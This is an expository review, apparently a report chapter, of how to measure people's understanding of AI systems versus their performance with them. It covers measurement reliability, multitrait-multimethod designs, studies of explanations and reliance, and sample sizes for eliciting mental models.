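Two measures of exactly the same knowledge will still disagree if the scores contain error. Someone might misread a question, forget to draw an arrow they know about, or guess correctly. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not measurement error, from 0 to 1. Researchers can estimate it by giving the task twice, for example, or by comparing scores on two halves of a test. The attenuation formula gives the effect of error on a correlation:

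observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

Random error makes each score more spread out, but it doesn't make the two scores rise and fall together, because the errors in one are unrelated to the errors in the other. A correlation divides how much two scores vary together by how spread out they are, so random error makes the correlation smaller.

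Suppose that a diagram score has a reliability of 0.6 and a prediction score has a reliability of 0.5. Knowledge accounts for 60% of the variance in the diagram score, and since the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, the standard deviation due to knowledge is √0.6, or 77% of the total. For the prediction score it is √0.5, or 71%. Even if both tasks measured identical knowledge, the correlation would be only 0.77 × 0.71, or about 0.55. The table shows this case and some others:

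| Reliabilities of the two scores | Observed correlation if the knowledge is identical | Observed correlation if the true correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

Diagrams and predictions could measure exactly the same thing and still correlate at only 0.35 if their reliabilities were 0.4 and 0.3. A researcher who ignored the reliabilities might conclude from that correlation that the two reveal mostly different things.

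Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.37 suggests a true correlation of about 0.68. But an observed correlation of 0.60 would give 1.10, and a correlation can't exceed 1. This could happen by chance, because the estimated reliabilities are too low, or because the two scores share some error. For example, a tired participant might do badly on both tasks whatever they know, which would raise the observed correlation above what the formula predicts.

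Reliability also depends on who takes part. Suppose differences in knowledge contribute 6 units of variance to a diagram score and error contributes 4. The reliability is then 6/10, or 0.6. If everyone has watched the same tutorial and they differ less in knowledge, those differences might contribute only 2 units. With the same task and the same amount of error, the reliability is then 2/6, or 0.33. A reliability estimate from a study that mixed engineers and novices may therefore be too high for a study of novices alone.

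### Telling the causes apart

A study that measures one piece of knowledge with two methods gets a single correlation, and a low one could come from any of the three causes. Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring at least two pieces of knowledge, each with at least two methods. The researcher lists all the scores along both the top and side of a grid and fills in the correlations between them. They called the grid a multitrait-multimethod matrix, where the traits are the things the researcher wants to measure.

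Consider a study of an AI that approves or rejects loan applications. The researchers want to know whether people understand which inputs matter and when the system fails. In the diagram task, people draw arrows from the inputs to the decision and mark the conditions under which the AI makes mistakes. In the prediction task, they say which changes to an application would alter the decision, and which applications the AI would get wrong. Each person gets four scores, which makes six correlations. Here are four invented sets of results, with the six correlations listed in rows instead of a grid:

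| Scores | What they share | Methods agree | Method effect | Different knowledge | Mostly error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each score with itself (reliability) | Everything | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Inputs by diagram, inputs by prediction | Knowledge | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Failures by diagram, failures by prediction | Knowledge | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Inputs by diagram, failures by diagram | Method | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
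| Inputs by prediction, failures by prediction | Method | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Inputs by diagram, failures by prediction | Neither | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Failures by diagram, inputs by prediction | Neither | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When the methods agree, the highest correlations are between scores that measure the same knowledge. With a method effect, the highest correlations are between scores from the same method, so people who do well on one diagram do well on the other, whatever each diagram is about. Skill at drawing is a more likely explanation for the correlation of 0.65 between the two diagram scores than a real connection between knowing the inputs and knowing the failures. A real connection can't be the main cause, because the two kinds of knowledge would then also correlate when the researchers measured one by diagram and the other by prediction, and that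 correlation is only 0.15.

In the column for different knowledge, the diagram and prediction scores for inputs hardly correlate, although both are reliable. The two diagram scores hardly correlate either, so they don't mainly reflect drawing skill. This pattern would indicate a real divergence, in which naming the inputs and predicting their effects require separate kinds of knowledge.

The last column describes the same people as the first, but with much noisier scores. It is very similar to the column for different knowledge, and only the reliabilities distinguish the two. A study that leaves out reliability could easily report measurement noise as a real divergence.

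Resick, Murase and colleagues (2010), in *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability*, built a matrix like this from real data. They had 56 teams of four students run a city in the game SimCity 4. An earthquake damaged the city halfway through. Before the final round, each student judged the same ten decisions in three ways. They rated how related each pair of decisions was, ranked the decisions by priority, and rated the importance of each one separately.

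The researchers gave every team two scores on each measure. Quality was how closely the members' answers matched those of three experts, and similarity was how closely they matched each other. These are the correlations between methods:

| Methods compared | Quality | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness ratings and priority rankings | −0.05 | 0.42 |
| Relatedness ratings and importance ratings | 0.09 | 0.23 |
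| Priority rankings and importance ratings | 0.37 | 0.02 |

The two scores from the same method were more closely related. Quality and similarity correlated at 0.37 for the relatedness ratings, 0.63 for the rankings and 0.62 for the importance ratings. This resembles a method effect, but part of the correlation is unavoidable, because if all four members of a team give nearly the same answers as the experts, they must also give nearly the same answers as each other. Knowing a loan system's inputs and knowing when it fails have no such built-in connection, so they are a better pair for this kind of test.

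The disagreement between the quality scores looks more like a difference in the knowledge they measure. Rankings and importance ratings, which both concern which decisions matter most, agreed to some extent. Neither agreed with the relatedness ratings, which concern how the decisions affect each other. The correlation matrix doesn't include reliabilities, so measurement error could have lowered all of these correlations, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. For error alone to reduce a perfect correlation to 0.09, both scores would need reliabilities of about 0.09. A score that noisy should not correlate above about 0.30 with anything else, but the quality of the relatedness ratings correlated 0.33 with the city's final population.

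Resick and colleagues found that, of the three measures, only the relatedness ratings predicted how quickly a team dealt with the earthquake damage and how many residents its city ended up with. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had found across 23 studies that every kind of method was related to team performance, so the other two measures may have failed here because of this particular game or by chance. Unlike the results from Evans and colleagues, these scores are for whole teams, so they can't show directly that two methods disagree about the same person.

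## What studies of AI explanations found when they measured both performance and understanding

The teams in the SimCity experiment had to make every decision themselves, but a person who works with an AI can leave decisions to it. Their score may then reflect the AI's accuracy rather than their own knowledge. If 85% of an AI's recommendations on whether to approve loans are correct, a user who accepts all of them will also be right 85% of the time, even without understanding the AI or knowing anything about loans.

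### How reliance affects the score

For a yes-or-no decision, the accuracy of the user and AI together has two parts:

joint accuracy = AI's accuracy × share of correct recommendations accepted + AI's error rate × share of wrong recommendations rejected

Here are four people using the loan system:

| User | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
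| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Ignores the AI, and is right 85% of the time alone | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Often recognises the AI's mistakes | 95% | 60% | 90% |
| Recognises as many mistakes, but doubts the AI too often | 80% | 60% | 77% |

The user who accepts every recommendation gets the same score as the expert who ignores the AI. The user who doubts the AI too often catches 60% of its mistakes, yet scores 8 points lower than the user who accepts everything. Most recommendations are correct, so rejecting even a fifth of the correct ones lowers the score a lot.

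These users would benefit most from knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong, which *Beyond Accuracy*, by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, calls its error boundary. Knowing it is functional understanding, since a user can learn that the system does badly with self-employed applicants without knowing why. Users may soon notice the pattern if all the mistakes concern self-employed applicants, but experience won't help them predict mistakes that are scattered at random. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely compared different patterns of AI error.

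The joint score can also fall for reasons unrelated to the user. Narayanan and Feigh (2025) studied three-member teams of people and AI in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*. They note that two agents with incompatible models work badly together, so an operator who understood the AI could still get a poor result.

### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

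Most experiments that measured both understanding and performance date from before 2025 and used simple or simulated AI systems. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked whether people's results on a prediction task show how well they will make real decisions with an AI's help.

The study used photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgements either by showing four other plates it considered similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Both kinds of explanation could reveal the AI's mistakes. For a plate of churros with chocolate, for example, it showed pictures of sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

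In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw each plate's true fat content and the AI's explanation, then said what the AI would decide. In the decision experiment, 102 people made their own judgments about the plates: 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone and 18 had no AI. Everyone who saw explanations saw one kind for half of the plates and the other kind for the rest.

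| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by people making predictions | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making decisions | 37% | 63% |

People caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates, but the prediction scores did not indicate this benefit. Preferences were even more misleading, because people who made decisions preferred the AI that listed ingredients and trusted it more, although they caught fewer of its mistakes. They rated their understanding of the two AIs about the same.

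Overall accuracy also obscures the difference. Seeing similar plates raised people's accuracy by 15 points when the AI was wrong, which was a quarter of the time, but lowered it by 3 points the rest of the time. Across all cases, that is a gain of 3.75 points and a loss of 2.25. The net advantage of 1.5 points was too small for Buçinca and colleagues to detect.

These results also show how reliance can inflate a score. People with no AI were right 46% of the time, and people with explanations 74%. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%. The participants rejected more than half of the wrong recommendations, but they also rejected about a fifth of the correct ones, which offset the gain.

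The prediction task had a similar weakness. People saw the true fat content, and the AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who ignored the explanation and always gave the true answer would have scored 75%. The average score was 64%. When the explanation contained a mistake, people correctly predicted the AI's decision only about 40% of the time, perhaps because many gave the true answer instead.

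Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation when making a prediction but can skip it when making a decision. They also had 11 people think aloud while making decisions. Eight preferred to see similar plates, as most people in the prediction experiment had. Thinking aloud may have made them study the explanations more closely. But they were mostly graduate students in a laboratory, while the earlier participants were online workers, so the difference in results may come from who took part.

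The decision experiment included few AI errors. If the errors came at the same points as in the prediction experiment, each person saw only three with each kind of explanation. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

### Knowing the formula and missing its mistakes

A prediction task can also favour the version of an AI whose mistakes people are less likely to correct. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. One version of the formula used eight features, and another used only two, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot of floor area. Some people could see the formula, while others saw only the price it produced. Both versions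 gave the same price for nearly every apartment, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the formula.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom worked without a formula. For each apartment, the rest guessed what price the formula would give, saw that price, and then gave their own estimate. Those who could see the two-feature formula guessed its prices most accurately, but this doesn't require much understanding, since they could calculate the answer from the numbers on the screen. Those who could see the eight-feature formula could also calculate the answer, but they guessed less accurately than people whose formula was hidden.

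Being able to predict the formula didn't change how closely people followed it. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed its prices no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature formula followed theirs, though they said they were slightly more confident in it. Following the formula more closely would have improved their estimates, because on average it was more accurate than they were.

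The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom, which was far too much. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and more typical American prices gave the same results.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, people who could see the two-feature formula had just guessed, correctly, that it would give a very high price, and that number may have raised their own estimate. People who couldn't see the formula seem to have assumed that it would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed that it would give a lower price. That guess was wrong, but it gave them a better starting point for their own estimate. Second, people who were busy with the formula's details may not have noticed how strange the apartment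 was.

In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every apartment's price before they heard about the formula. They later saw its prices and could revise their estimates. The researchers scored how far each person moved towards the formula's price. Someone who first said $1.0 million, saw a price of $1.4 million and settled on $1.2 million had moved half of the distance and scored 0.5. Scores did not differ significantly between people shown the two-feature formula and people using the hidden eight-feature one. Seeing the formula also no longer made people worse at correcting its mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked at each apartment without distraction.

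The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the step of guessing the formula's price. People who could see the formula still corrected its mistakes less, so making that guess can't be the whole explanation. Half of the participants saw a message in red about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, showing the formula made no significant difference. This fits the idea that the formula distracted people, although the researchers did not measure attention directly.

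A person who knows that the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom understands its structure well enough to see why it fails. They still have to notice the third bathroom and consider whether anyone would pay that much for it. The prediction task tests neither step, because the correct answer is the formula's price, even when that price is absurd.

### Better descriptions without better predictions

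People's predictions about an AI can also disagree with their written accounts of it. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) collected both from 124 students with no training in AI. The students watched an AI agent play a simple game in which its tank attacked one of four objects at a time. The agent had learned through trial and error which attacks earned points. Koujalgi and colleagues later rescored the students' predictions with partial credit.

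The students predicted the target before each of 14 attacks. After each attack, they saw reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither, depending on their group. Reward bars showed the agent's estimate of the points it would get from each of six sources, such as destroying an enemy fort. Saliency maps showed which objects had most affected the agent's estimates. Both explanations came after the attack, so they could help only with later predictions.

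At the end, the students described how the agent worked. The researchers gave 25% for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies instead of friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added or removed a few points for other details.

Students who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than students who saw neither, but they did not predict it better overall. At three of the 14 attacks, students who saw both had the lowest accuracy of the four groups, and students who saw neither had the highest. Anderson and colleagues think the extra information overwhelmed the students who saw both, and some of the students' comments support this. The three low scores are weak evidence by themselves, because each group would come last at three or four of the 14 attacks if the groups did not differ.

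How the researchers scored the descriptions helps explain the disagreement. A student could earn 75% by saying that the agent is consistent, tries to score points and attacks enemies, but couldn't use any of this to predict which of two enemies it would attack. For that, the student would need to know that the agent tended to attack large, healthy targets, though this tendency had exceptions.

At the sixth attack, one student who had seen both explanations wrote that the agent "attacks enemies with more HP" (health) and predicted the wrong target. A student who had seen no explanations predicted correctly, reasoning that the target had the lowest health of all the enemies. Under the marking scheme, the first student's idea would earn credit and the second student's would not.

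The students could also learn something true about the agent that hardly affected its choices. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked at random, hitting its own side and losing points. It no longer attacked at random in the game, but its reward bars still included a predicted loss from hitting its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. Eight students noticed this excessive caution, and all of them had seen the reward bars. They had gained some structural understanding, but it would rarely have changed a prediction, because the agent seemed to attack friends only when it had no other option.

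Among students who had seen no reward bars, those with gaming or engineering experience tended to write better descriptions, but this experience had little or no relation to prediction scores in any group.

### Recent experiments with language models

The CoAuthor experiment is one of the few recent studies to measure both knowledge and performance with a language model. Writers who watched the longer video scored higher on the quiz about the tool but left more errors than those who watched the shorter one. They also tended to rate the tool as easier to use, although this difference did not meet the stricter threshold that Rismani and colleagues set because they were testing several ratings. A researcher's choice of video would therefore depend on whether they looked at the quiz and ratings or counted errors.

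The longer video's content had little to do with the mistakes the writers needed to catch. A person can correct a misspelt word without knowing that the tool filters its suggestions or where it sends the text in the Instruction Box, so it would not be surprising if the two scores were unrelated. The negative result is harder to explain, and the interviews offer little help. Writers in both groups said they chose suggestions that sounded like them or fitted the sentence, and nobody mentioned leaving a known error in place. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions.

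Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, inferred people's understanding from their decisions. Participants answered questions about speech in a foreign language and could accept a machine translation or ask for a professional one, so a good decision depended on knowing when the machine was likely to be wrong. They got better at this with practice, mainly by noticing superficial signs of error. A transcript of the speech also helped.

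This is a good way to study reliance, because it rewards people for recognising the AI's mistakes. But people who knew some of the original language improved more, and they may have been checking the translation instead of predicting where the AI would fail. The method can't separate those two abilities. Because it uses the same decisions to measure both performance and understanding, it also can't show whether the two diverge.

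Many language models now write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and this text looks like an explanation. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in the reasoning affect later ones. They used reasoning that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote for school maths problems the models always solved. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause.

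Each of the 80 participants, all with university degrees, answered 50 questions. In each question, they had to pick the only one of four marked sentences that was a cause of a later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither experience with AI nor time spent on a question was related to accuracy.

One of the problems asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that affects this step is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model starts planning what to find first. Another earlier sentence gives the same distance, which makes it a natural choice, but deleting it makes no difference, perhaps because the distance is also in the problem.

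On half of the questions, at least 50% of people chose the same answer, but the most popular answer was right on only 10 of these 25 questions (40%). Someone guessing would get at least 10 right about 7% of the time. So agreement between readers was not good evidence that they were right. For Qwen-3, people averaged 21%, clearly below chance, which suggests that their intuitions led them to wrong answers.

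Levy and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't take reasoning text at face value. The result supports this, but the test covers only one kind of understanding. If two sentences contain the same information, deleting either one may change nothing, even if the model uses both. A change in the next sentence also may not affect the final answer. Someone could fail this test and still know that the model multiplied three sprints by three days by 60 metres.

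The study did not measure performance, but its arithmetic problems show how far performance and understanding could diverge. Participants could presumably have checked the model's answers themselves and judged them well, even though they didn't know which sentences had led to those answers.

### Cases where the measures agreed

Understanding and performance have also improved together. In *Tell me more*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) gave people structural knowledge of a music recommender, then had them adjust the recommender to their own taste. People quickly built sound mental models of how it reasoned, and those whose models improved most were significantly more likely to get it working to their satisfaction.

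People couldn't succeed at this task by accepting every recommendation, because they had to change what the recommender did, and knowing what it responds to helps people make good changes. The evidence has two weaknesses. Satisfaction is the user's own judgment, which may differ from how well the recommender worked. Also, people who were more interested in the task may have both learned more and adjusted the recommender more carefully, so their better understanding may not have caused the better results.

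Rismani and colleagues cite a similar example from driving research. Drivers who understood how adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead were better able to override unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only how to operate it. Understanding what the system responds to can help a driver recognise when to take over.

Some of the experiments with conflicting results also found some agreement between performance and rated understanding. In the food experiment, people who saw either kind of explanation made more correct decisions than people who saw recommendations alone (74% against 68%), and they rated their understanding slightly higher. Ratings matched performance when comparing people who had an explanation with people who didn't, but not when comparing the two kinds of explanation.

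In the tank game, the reward bars improved students' descriptions and some of their predictions. Most students expected the agent to protect its friends from enemy tanks, but it ignored those tanks unless they were the only enemies left. Both groups with reward bars predicted this behavior better than the groups without them, because the bars showed that destroying a fort was worth more. The prediction was still hard for them. At the fourth attack, where the agent ignored a tank, 77% of all students chose the wrong target.

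### Which measures tend to disagree

The table compares how the measures of understanding or opinion related to performance on the task:

| Study | Measures compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | Improvement in mental model, and success in adjusting the recommender | Agreed |
| Anderson and colleagues | Written description, and predictions | Explanations improved descriptions but not predictions overall |
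| Buçinca and colleagues | Predictions, and catching the AI's mistakes | No difference in predictions, but a large one in mistakes caught |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Preference and trust, and catching the AI's mistakes | Opposite |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Predictions, and correcting the formula's mistakes | People who saw the two-feature formula predicted it best, but seeing a formula made people worse at correcting it |
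| Rismani and colleagues | Quiz about the tool, and errors in the letter | Opposite |

The most consistent disagreement is between measures of whether people can predict what an AI will do and measures of whether they notice when it is wrong. Noticing a mistake requires attention and knowledge of the subject, such as how much people will pay for a bathroom, and a prediction task measures neither. Preference and trust are also poor guides to whether people catch mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations made people trust a biased model almost ten times as much as truthful explanations that revealed the bias did.

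Descriptions and predictions seem to disagree less strongly. They mostly agreed in the ranking experiment, where a complete description stated the rule itself. In the tank game, a student could get a high mark for describing general principles that did not determine most of the choices. Whether the two measures agree may depend on how much detail the marking scheme requires.

Six comparisons are too few to estimate how often any pair of measures disagrees. Researchers may also be more likely to write about surprising disagreements, and the experiments on mistakes deliberately used errors that a careful person could catch. If only an expert could recognise the errors, every group would catch few of them and the groups would look alike.

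The scores themselves are hard to compare. People got 64% of the predictions about food right and 29% of the questions about reasoning text, but the food task had two possible answers and the reasoning task had four. One common correction for guessing is:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting for chance gives (0.64 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.28 for the food task and (0.29 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.05 for the reasoning text. The corrected scores still don't mean the same thing, because a person could get 75% in the food task by reporting the true fat content and ignoring the AI. The apartment experiments measured errors in dollars, which have no equivalent chance level.

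Most of these studies also compared groups, and two measures can move in opposite directions between groups even if they rise together among the people within each group. Suppose that three people can see a formula. They score 6, 7 and 8 out of 10 at predicting its output, and catch 2, 3 and 4 of its mistakes, respectively. Three others can't see it. They score 2, 3 and 4 at predicting its output, and catch 4, 5 and 6 mistakes. On average, the people who see the formula predict better but catch fewer mistakes. Within each group, though, the better predictors catch more mistakes. A researcher who compared only the averages might conclude that understanding the formula makes people worse at catching its mistakes, when the cause could be something else about having the formula on the screen.

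## What ten to twelve participants can show, and when performance can stand in for understanding

Hoffman and colleagues propose eliciting mental models from 10 to 12 people. If the quality of those mental models aligns with task performance, they propose measuring only performance in later studies.

This proposal combines discovering which mental models people hold with estimating how closely the quality of those models is related to performance. Twelve people are often enough for discovery but far too few for estimation.

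### Discovering what people believe

Suppose that some users of a loan AI wrongly believe it has checked the applicant's documents. If a share p of users believe this, a user picked at random has a chance of 1 − p of not believing it. The chance that none of n such users believes it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one who does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of users with the misconception | Chance of finding it with 10 people | With 12 people | With 30 people | People needed for a 95% chance |
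|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 93% | Over 99% | 14 |
| 10% | 65% | 72% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 46% | 79% | 59 |

A study of twelve people will usually reveal a misconception that 20% of users hold, but more often than not it will miss one that 5% hold. A rare misconception can still matter. Perhaps few programmers believe that a coding agent can't read their password files, but any one of those who do could leak a company's secrets.

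The formula holds only if the researcher notices the misconception in every participant who has it. If interviews reveal it only half the time, a misconception that 20% of users hold is as hard to find as one that 10% hold and that interviews always reveal, and the chance of finding it with 12 participants drops from 93% to 72%. Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, similarly notes that discovery depends on whether people are willing and able to reveal what they know, and whether the researcher can recognise it.

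Finding a misconception also doesn't show how common it is. If three of 12 randomly chosen people have it, the 95% interval for the share of all users who have it runs from about 5% to 57%. If none of the 12 have it, the true share could still be as high as 22%.

In the ranking experiment, about 8% of the 1,250 participants predicted the algorithm well but described it poorly. A researcher who drew only 12 of the participants at random would have had a 37% chance of picking none of these people, and might have concluded that everyone who predicted well understood the algorithm.

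### Whom to choose

Hoffman and colleagues say that the 10 to 12 people should be representative, but they don't say how to select them. With random selection, every user has the same chance of taking part. With quotas, the researcher decides how many people to include from each user group. With maximum-variation selection, the researcher looks for people who differ as much as possible, for example in experience, technical knowledge and the cases they have seen.

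Suppose a fifth of the loan AI's users are new to the job, and 40% of these new users, but no experienced users, think the AI has checked the documents. Then 8% of all users have this belief. Twelve people chosen at random have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. A quota of six new and six experienced users raises the chance to 95%. But about 20% of this sample would have the belief, two and a half times the true share, so the researcher would have to weight the two groups before estimating how common the belief is. A quota that matched the workforce would include only two or three new users and do little better than random selection.

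Maximum-variation selection can find unusual ideas with even fewer people, at least in theory. Van Rijnsoever simulated 1,100 populations of 5,000 information sources, such as people or documents, and counted how many sources a researcher would need to find every idea. With 101 ideas, each present in fewer than 10% of sources on average, random selection generally took more than 1,000 sources. About 46 were enough when each new source had to add at least one new idea, and about 20 when the researcher always chose the source that added the most new ideas.

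These figures make deliberate selection look easier than it is. The figure of 46 leaves out sources the researcher rejected for adding nothing new. To get down to 20, the researcher would need to know in advance who believes what, which is what the study is trying to find out. The most efficient method also found each idea only one to three times, so the researcher would have little evidence that an odd remark reflected a real belief.

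The right meaning of "representative" therefore depends on the study's purpose. To discover mental models, the sample should cover the kinds of users who are likely to think differently from one another. To estimate how common a mental model is, or how it relates to performance, the researcher also needs to know how likely each kind of user was to be selected.

A sample should cover different technical backgrounds, since background affects how people respond to explanations. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 XAI user studies. Of the 152 that tested only lay users, 107 showed no evidence that the researchers had asked about technical background. A sample should also cover different nationalities, because twelve people from one country may share everyday ideas about computers that users elsewhere don't have. Linxen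 (2021) found that 73% of the findings at CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction, came from Western samples.

### What interview studies say about the number

In *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, Caine found that twelve was the most common sample size at the 2014 conference, where samples ranged from 1 to 916,000. Peters and Carman found no justification for the sample size in 88% of the XAI studies they reviewed, including all 27 that used only qualitative methods such as interviews.

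Some evidence supports a sample of about 12. Qualitative researchers often stop interviewing when they reach saturation, the point at which further interviews add little or nothing new. Hennink and Kaiser (2021), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed studies that tested when this happens. Apart from a few outliers, the studies reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews, with an average of 12 or 13.

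This gives the proposal some support, but it may not apply to AI users. In most of the samples, the participants were similar to one another, and 14 of the 16 articles with interview or focus group data were about health. A study that looked for broad themes across four countries needed 20 to 40 interviews.

The tests can also miss rare beliefs. Researchers typically code a full set of interviews, then count how many interviews they needed to find about 90% of the ideas in that set. In one study, nine interviews contained 91% of the ideas found in all 25. That percentage doesn't account for ideas that none of the 25 people mentioned.

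In the same study, the researchers needed 16 to 24 interviews to understand the ideas fully, including their nuances. Eliciting a mental model is closer to this second goal.

Hennink and Kaiser object to formulas like the one above because researchers rarely know how common an idea is before they start and rarely choose interviewees at random. This is a good reason not to use the formula to prove that 12 people are enough, but a researcher can still try several values of p to check what 12 people could miss.

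Some researchers prefer to judge sample size by "information power". According to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a study needs fewer people if it has a narrow aim, a specific group of participants, an established theory and good interviews. A study that asks experienced loan officers what makes a particular AI reject an application would need fewer people than one that asks the public how AI works.

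### Estimating the relation with performance

Suppose that a researcher scores the mental models of 12 people and finds a correlation of 0.5 with their performance. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval is to convert the correlation, r, to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Here z is 0.549 and the standard error is 1/√9, or 0.333. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −0.104 and 1.203, which convert back to correlations of −0.10 and 0.83. The result is therefore compatible with a very close relation and with no relation at all. With 100 people, the interval would be 0.34 to 0.63.

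If the true correlation is 0.5, a study needs about 29 people to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation. With 12 people, the chance is a little under 40%. The observed correlation in a study that small must be at least 0.58 to be significant, so a significant result will overestimate the true value.

Error in the scores makes this worse. If the diagram and prediction scores have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.27, and the researcher needs about 100 people to detect it.

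Hoffman and colleagues don't say how strong the correlation must be before researchers can measure performance instead of mental models. Even if the correlation were exactly 0.5, performance would account for only a quarter of the variation in the quality of people's mental models. Many people would score high with a poor model or low with a good one.

Hoffman and colleagues' test of their own satisfaction scale shows how hard it is to interpret results from a small group. Eight volunteers gave good explanations an average of 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They nevertheless concluded that the scale was valid, based on this test and a survey of 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers.

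### Comparing the best and worst performers

Hoffman and colleagues also suggest comparing the mental models of the best and worst performers, which is a good way to discover differences in what they believe about the system. If five of the six best users of the loan AI know that it does badly with self-employed applicants, and none of the six worst do, that difference may explain their scores. The comparison also saves money, because the researcher can test everyone's performance but elicit mental models only from these two groups.

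Choosing people with extreme scores on one measure makes a relation easier to detect but also inflates its apparent strength, as Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) explain in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*. Suppose 60 people use the AI, the true correlation between their performance and the quality of their mental models is 0.5, and both scores follow bell curves. If the researcher elicits mental models from only the top six and bottom six performers, the expected correlation is about 0.72, so performance appears to account for about half of the variation in model quality instead of a quarter. A true correlation of 0.3 would look like 0.49.

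This happens because a correlation depends on how widely the scores vary. The top and bottom tenths of a bell curve combined have about 3.2 times the variance of the whole. Each extra point of performance still goes with the same average difference in model quality, but the scores are more spread out, so performance explains more of the variation in model quality. A formula can correct for this, though Preacher and colleagues had not seen it used in any recent study that chose people this way.

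Leaving out people with intermediate skill can also hide how performance relates to understanding. If Buchner and colleagues are right about the sugar factory, better control goes with worse answers to questions about the factory only among people partway through learning. A researcher who interviewed only complete beginners and experts would conclude that good control goes with good understanding.

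Luck can also separate the best performers from the worst. The best and worst of the simulated sugar factory managers followed the same rule, so comparing real managers like them would reveal no difference in their mental models. Preacher (2015) points out in *Extreme Groups Designs* that extreme scores are the most likely to change when people take a test again. He thinks comparing extreme groups is most useful in pilot studies, where researchers look for promising patterns to test later.

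### Why a correlation between people is not enough

With a few hundred participants, a researcher could accurately estimate the correlation between task performance and understanding of the AI. Even if the correlation is strong, an explanation that improves performance may not improve understanding.

Medical researchers have the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are outcomes they can measure sooner or more cheaply than the one that matters to patients. Fleming and DeMets argue in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that a treatment's effect on the surrogate must reliably predict its effect on the real outcome, and that a correlation between the two outcomes is not enough.

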